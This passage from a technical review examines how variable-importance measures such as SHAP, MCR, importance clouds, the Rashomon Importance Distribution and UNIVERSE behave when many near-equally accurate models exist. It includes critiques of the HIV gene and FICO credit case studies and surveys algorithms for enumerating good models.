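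The argument about imitation applies less directly to SHAP, since exact SHAP values are computed from the model itself. But Rudin also objects that explanations leave out too much, and a list of how much credit each variable gets does not show how the model combines them. Her alternative, using an interpretable model instead, is plausible for tabular data. On the FICO credit data, which the company released for a contest in explaining black boxes, Rudin and colleagues found a decision tree with seven leaves and an accuracy of about 72%, close to that of the best black boxes.

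But using an interpretable model doesn't remove the problem of many good models. The X1-only model is easy to understand, yet it would still mislead anyone who used it to learn what affects the outcome.

### How much SHAP values differ in practice

Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, and compared their SHAP values for cases where all five predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 pairwise comparisons, the two models' rankings of the variables had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For 200 people in a census dataset, a boosted-tree model and the logistic regression predicted the same income class, but the models' three most important variables differed for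 99.5% of the people. Sex was typically among the top three only for the logistic regression.

However, the models were only roughly equal in accuracy, averaging 79.2% for the logistic regression and 81.8–82.7% for the others. Models that predict the same class can also give different probabilities. The study computed SHAP values exactly for the trees but estimated them by sampling for the logistic regression, which may account for part of the gap in SHAP results.

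Thackshanaramana B concludes that the model class drives the disagreement. In a further test, boosted-tree models with different random seeds agreed perfectly, but the seed probably had no effect under default settings, so the test may have compared identical models. The study also looked only at models that standard fitting methods produced. The two-variable example shows that good models within one class can disagree completely.

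Some disagreement comes from SHAP itself, because most versions estimate the values from random samples. Hwang and colleagues compared the effect of retraining a model with the effect of rerunning SHAP on the same model. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on datasets of 392 and 988 cases, but rerunning SHAP caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 cases. For one neural network trained on credit data, the top variable differed in 43% of pairs of SHAP runs. An analyst should therefore rerun SHAP on one model before attributing differences to the choice of model.

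Other explanation methods have similar problems. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods other than SHAP on neural networks that differed only in the random aspects of their training. Networks that performed similarly and predicted the same class could still base the prediction on different inputs. Larger sets of good networks did not necessarily show more disagreement.

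### Shapley values across many good models

In *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021) build a cloud from Shapley values instead of model reliance. They use SAGE, a method related to SHAP that divides a model's reduction in loss among its variables. Like model reliance, SAGE therefore measures how much each variable matters to the model's accuracy. They compute SAGE values for about 350 good logistic regressions, then report each variable's average and an interval in which another good model's value would probably fall. On the Broward County data, the interval for race includes zero, which is consistent with Dong and Rudin's result.

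Their second study predicts deaths in intensive care from 21 variables, using records of 20,000 patients. The rankings by SHAP on the best model and by average importance over the good models have six of their top seven variables in common, so a single model was a fair guide to the most important ones. Creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, ranks 14th by SHAP and 13th by the average. But it is among the top seven in 19 of the 350 good models, which neither ranking shows.

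The average depends on which models Ning and colleagues sample. Their statistical method treats the models as separate studies, although all were fitted to the same data. For strongly correlated variables, they also replace negative values with positive ones, because they hypothesise that large negative values are artefacts. This can make an unhelpful variable look important. *Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models* (Ning, Liu and Liu, 2022) extends the method beyond regression.

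Averaging can also hide differences between models, so *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) keeps only the statements about SHAP values that hold for every good model. It ranks one variable above another if the first gets more credit in every good model, and otherwise leaves the two unranked. It leaves out any variable that raises the prediction in some good models and lowers it in others.

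The method still gives informative results for house prices, with a tolerance of about $200 of extra error. For the third most expensive house, the quality of materials and finish contributes the most to the predicted price in every good model. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage lowers the predicted price in the best model but not in some other good models, so the method leaves it out.

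Laberge and colleagues also studied random forests that predict income. For one woman with a low predicted chance of a high income, gender gets almost no credit in any of the forests. They suggest that a company could use such a result in court, but this goes too far. The forests draw on the same 1,000 trees and each contains at least 798 of them, so any two share at least 596. Other good models may differ more. The data also include a family relationship variable, with values such as "husband" and "wife", which can stand in for gender.

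Requiring complete agreement can also leave very little to report. In the two-variable example with a 5% tolerance, some good models give X1 a slightly negative weight and others give X2 one. For the case with X1 = X2 = 1, the method would therefore leave out both variables, even though every good model uses at least one.

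## Importance across new samples and with unmeasured variables

A Rashomon set depends on the sample as well as on the model class and the tolerance. Donnelly and colleagues showed this in a 2023 paper with Monk 3, an artificial dataset of 124 cases. They drew 500 bootstrap resamples, each with 124 cases picked at random from the original with replacement, and found all the good decision trees for each one. The number of good trees per resample ranged from as few as ten to more than ten thousand.

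The range of importance among good models (MCR) also changed between resamples. In one resample, reliance on the variable X2 ran from −0.1 to 0.33 in the difference version, so some good trees did not rely on it. In another, it ran from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good tree relied on it. Two researchers studying the same process could reach opposite conclusions just because their samples differed.

### How the Rashomon Importance Distribution works

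The Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID) averages over many resamples. To calculate it for one variable, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Draw a bootstrap resample and find its Rashomon set.
2. Measure the variable's importance in every model in that set.
3. For each possible value k, work out what share of the models have an importance of at most k.
4. Repeat this for many resamples and average the shares.

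Suppose one resample has 10 good models, 4 of which do not rely on the variable, and another has 10,000, of which 1,000 do not. The shares are 40% and 10%, and RID averages them to estimate a 25% probability of no importance. Pooling all the models would give about 10%, because almost all of them come from the second resample. A model that is good in many resamples enters the average many times, so stable models count for more. For classes with infinitely many models, such as linear models, RID uses volume in the space of weights instead of a count.

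RID works with any importance measure that has fixed upper and lower limits, including SHAP. RID based on SHAP would no longer depend on one fitted model, but it would still measure changes in the predictions, not in the loss.

To keep the error in an averaged share below t, except with probability δ, the analyst needs at least

B = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2t²)

resamples. An error of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738. That guarantee covers one variable and one value of k. Extending it to 100 variables at once would take about 1,660. The formula also covers only the error from stopping after B resamples. If the original 124 cases are unrepresentative, more resampling does not help.

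### Does RID describe the data-generating process?

Donnelly and colleagues prove that RID approaches the importance of variables in the data-generating process. Their proof assumes that when a Rashomon set's losses come close to the true function's loss, its importance values also come close to the true ones. They show that this assumption holds for linear models when the truth is linear, the data are unlimited and importance means a variable's weight. They prove a similar result for additive models, which sum a separate curve for each variable. In both proofs, the tolerance shrinks to zero, until only the true model is left.

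In practice the tolerance stays above zero, which matters when variables are correlated. In the two-variable example with a correlation of 0.9, the true model's reliance on X1, measured as a difference, is 0.50. With unlimited data, every resample has the same Rashomon set, and the average reliance in that set is 0.61 at a 5% tolerance and 0.52 at 1%. More data would not remove the gap between these averages and the true value unless the analyst also reduced the tolerance.

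If X2 were a perfect copy of X1, the assumption would fail, because any two weights that add up to 1 would give the same loss. The X1-only model would have a reliance of 2.00 on X1 and the X2-only model a reliance of 0, and both would stay in the Rashomon set even at zero tolerance. No amount of data could show which of the two variables the outcome depends on.

### Tests on simulated data

Donnelly and colleagues tested RID with small decision trees on four artificial processes whose true functions they knew. In the first test, they took the number of irrelevant variables as known and checked whether each method ranked those variables lowest. RID, variable importance clouds and three measures based on random forests always did, but SHAP values for a random forest did not always do so. This test is fairly easy, and its results give no reason to prefer RID to a simpler random-forest measure.

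In the second, harder test, they used a single training set to compute an interval for each variable's importance, leaving out outlying values. They then measured the true function's reliance on the variable in 500 new datasets and counted how often it fell inside the interval. RID's intervals contained it about 95% of the time. Each method that fitted only one model per resample almost always failed for at least one variable. RID's intervals were about as wide as the other methods', so width does not explain the difference.

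A further run compared RID with clouds at three tolerances. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates.

| Process | Cases | Relevant variables | RID | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 1,000 | 4 of 10 | 90–91% | 83–90% |
| Friedman | 200 | 5 of 6 | 87–89% | 61–76% |
| Monk 1 (no noise) | 124 | 3 of 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Monk 3 | 124 | 3 of 6 | 99–100% | 75–79% |

RID also depended less on the tolerance, which partly addresses the complaint that the analyst's choice of tolerance determines the result. But the three tolerances tested were close together, at 75%, 100% and 125% of the original choice.

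For the last test, they generated 50 new datasets from each process and measured how much the intervals from different datasets overlapped, with 1 meaning identical intervals. On the noisy processes, the median overlap was 0.69 for RID and below 0.55 for both MCR and clouds. On each of these processes, MCR and clouds sometimes gave two intervals for the same variable that did not overlap, which never happened with RID. This is good evidence that RID is stable, although it comes from small problems with at most ten variables.

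### The HIV study

HIV can lie dormant in a person's cells, and researchers are looking for ways to reactivate and target it. Donnelly and colleagues used RID to search for genes linked to high HIV activity in data on 74,031 infected cells from two donors. They took the 7,307 cells with the most HIV RNA and an equal number of the others, for a total of 14,614. They kept the 100 measurements of gene activity and DNA packaging that individually best separated the two groups, and ran RID with 738 resamples on trees at most three questions deep.

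The top-ranked gene was LINC00486, which produces an RNA molecule but no protein. The probability that its importance was above zero was 78.4%. Donnelly and colleagues knew of no earlier research linking it to HIV, but it can promote Epstein–Barr virus infection by activating NF-κB, which also regulates HIV. Three other highly ranked genes had known links to HIV. This is encouraging, but a count of such links among the low-ranked genes would make the evidence stronger.

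The 78.4% is the share of good trees, averaged over resamples, that relied on the gene at least slightly. It is not the probability that the gene affects HIV. In 96.2% of resamples, the MCR range included zero, so at least one good tree did not rely on the gene. Donnelly and colleagues consider this a weakness of MCR, and they present RID's result as strong evidence that the gene "is necessary for good models". The MCR figure contradicts that claim, because it shows that the gene was rarely necessary for a good tree.

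The percentage also depends on how RID counts trees. A tree that splits on A and then B can make exactly the same predictions as one that splits on B and then A. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) reports a substantial number of such duplicates in the Rashomon sets of four datasets. RID counts each version separately, so a variable can gain weight because the same model can be written in many ways.

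The study had only two donors, and resampling their cells cannot show how the result would vary between people. RID also leaves out any uncertainty from the choice of the 100 measurements, because that choice came before the resampling. The gene may be associated with HIV because it affects the virus, because the virus changes the gene's activity, or because both reflect some other state of the cell. To find out, researchers would have to raise or lower the gene's activity in infected cells and then measure HIV. Such experiments cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor, so a shortlist of genes is useful even if it doesn't establish causes.

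### Allowing for unmeasured variables

RID still assumes that the data include every variable that matters. Donnelly and colleagues show why this is a problem in their paper on UNIVERSE, presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026. In FICO's credit data, the percentage of accounts with a balance looked important when it was the only variable, but the interval for its importance included zero once they added others. Unrecorded variables could change the conclusion in the same way.

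UNIVERSE gives an interval for the importance a variable would have in the true function of all the variables, measured or not. Suppose employment status is missing from a credit dataset. The true function consists of one model for employed applicants and another for unemployed ones, each using only measured variables. Either model may predict badly for the other group. But if the analyst can bound each model's error across all applicants, and the model class contains both models, then both belong to the Rashomon set defined by that bound.

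The method then makes several allowances:

- It raises the ceiling to allow for sampling error. With 10,000 cases, 10,000 good trees and a 10% chance of error, this adds 0.024 to the permitted error rate. It also adds the largest penalty that the tree-finding algorithm imposes for a tree's size.
- It widens the resulting range of importance at both ends to allow for error in measuring reliance.
- It widens the range again by the "drift", which is the most that a group model's reliance on the variable can differ between its own group and everyone else.

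An example from the paper's appendix shows the effect these allowances can have. Let X1, X2, X3 and U be fair coin flips, and suppose nobody records U. When U is 0, the outcome depends on whether X1 and X2 differ, and when U is 1, on whether X1 and X3 differ. Without U, no model can be more than 75% accurate, and a model can reach 75% using X1 and either X2 or X3. Dropping X2 and refitting therefore doesn't lower the best possible accuracy, although scrambling X2 in the true function would raise that function's error from 0 to 25%.

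If good models may have up to 25% error, their reliance on X2 ranges from 0 to 0.25, which includes the true value. But the model for U = 0 relies on X2 heavily in its own group and not at all in the other, so the drift is 0.5. Even with unlimited data, the final interval is −0.50 to 0.75, too wide to show whether X2 matters. This case is extreme because the hidden variable completely changes which variable is relevant, but it shows how much drift can widen the interval.

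Donnelly and colleagues tested the intervals on data about reoffending, university dropout, loan repayment and wine quality. They split each dataset in two and fitted a small tree to each half, excluding the first tree's variables from the second. They replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions and created an unmeasured variable by hiding which half each case came from. They then drew 100 samples at each size, from 100 to 500,000 cases. On all four datasets, the intervals contained the true importance more often than the target of 80%.

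These tests support the mathematics, but their conditions were easier than those in real use. They used the true ceiling and the true drift, both of which an analyst would have to guess. The hidden models were also small trees, the same class that the method searched. High coverage also does not show that an interval is informative, since a wide enough interval always contains the true value.

### The credit case

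Every near-optimal tree for FICO's data relies on the external risk estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The data leave out income and other likely predictors of default, so Donnelly and colleagues asked how much an unmeasured variable would have to matter before the score might become unnecessary.

The best tree is 71% accurate. If the group models could be slightly less accurate than that, down to 68% for everybody, the interval for the score's importance would include zero, even without drift. Allowing for drift weakens the conclusion further.

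Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other, more interpretable variables "could easily replace" the score. This goes further than the evidence, which shows only that the data cannot rule out such a replacement. Nobody has measured the hidden variable, and it may not exist. The score's apparent importance also depends on the model class. In the comparison by Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, the two most accurate models were not small trees, and they hardly relied on the score even though they used only measured variables.

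### Finding the Rashomon set

RID and UNIVERSE are practical only if an analyst can find the Rashomon set. With the HIV data, finding it took about 52 minutes per resample, or almost 27 days for 738 resamples on one machine. Donnelly and colleagues used up to 40 machines in parallel.

Decision trees have seen the most progress. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) list the trees from best to worst, so an analyst can stop after any number. This is up to 100 times faster than the 2022 method. To check how many trees an importance analysis needs, they measured each variable's importance by how much worse the best available trees became without it. The five most important variables according to the top 100 trees closely matched those from the top 10,000 in 26 of 29 datasets, compared with 19 for a single tree. The full rankings matched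 less well, with strong agreement in 17 datasets. These results don't show whether 100 trees would be enough for RID, which needs the spread of importance across the whole set.

In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) give up the guarantee of finding every good tree to gain speed. For each possible first question, their algorithm quickly fills in the rest of the tree and drops the question if that tree is too inaccurate. It still found almost all the good trees in most tests, and its running time grows in proportion to the number it finds.

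These methods accept only yes/no variables, so an analyst must first turn a number such as age into questions like "over 40?". *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) searches all possible cut-offs instead. Moving a cut-off past one case changes the number of errors by at most one, so if a cut-off gives ten errors too many, the algorithm can skip all cut-offs fewer than ten cases away. Heile and colleagues found that a coarse choice of cut-offs can hide important variables. The RID and UNIVERSE experiments used the 2022 method with yes/no variables, so they may have understated the importance of some continuous variables.

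For linear and logistic regression, the method in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) can list every small set of variables that gives a near-optimal model. This is the problem in Breiman's example of choosing five variables out of 30. The method keeps only the best weights for each set, although a model with other good weights can rely on the same variables to quite different degrees. For additive models, researchers approximate the Rashomon set by sampling weights around the best model. Heile and colleagues cite a 2025 method for prototype networks, which classify images by comparing parts of them with learned examples, but these are only one design of neural network.

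### Importance without a Rashomon set

Brian Williamson, Peter Gilbert and colleagues (2021) avoid the Rashomon set in *A General Framework for Inference on Algorithm-Agnostic Variable Importance*. They define a variable's importance as the drop in the best possible performance, across all functions and not just those in a chosen class, when predictors can no longer use that variable. Many models may reach the lowest loss, but that loss is a single number, so the analyst needs no tolerance. The analyst can estimate the lowest loss with and without the variable using any sufficiently flexible method.

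In the two-variable example with normal variables, this gives the same figures as dropping variables and refitting, which are 0.0475 for X1 or X2 alone and 0.95 for the pair. If the variables were perfect copies, each would have an importance of exactly zero, and there would be no need to choose between equally good models.

Like refitting, this definition does not describe a model already in use, and anyone choosing a replacement still needs to know how reliance varies across the Rashomon set. For deciding which variables to measure, Williamson and colleagues' definition is simpler and depends on fewer choices, as long as the analyst also tests overlapping variables as a group. Donnelly and colleagues point out that it does not account for unmeasured variables. In the coin-flip example, it would give both X2 and X3 an importance of zero, although the true function uses both.
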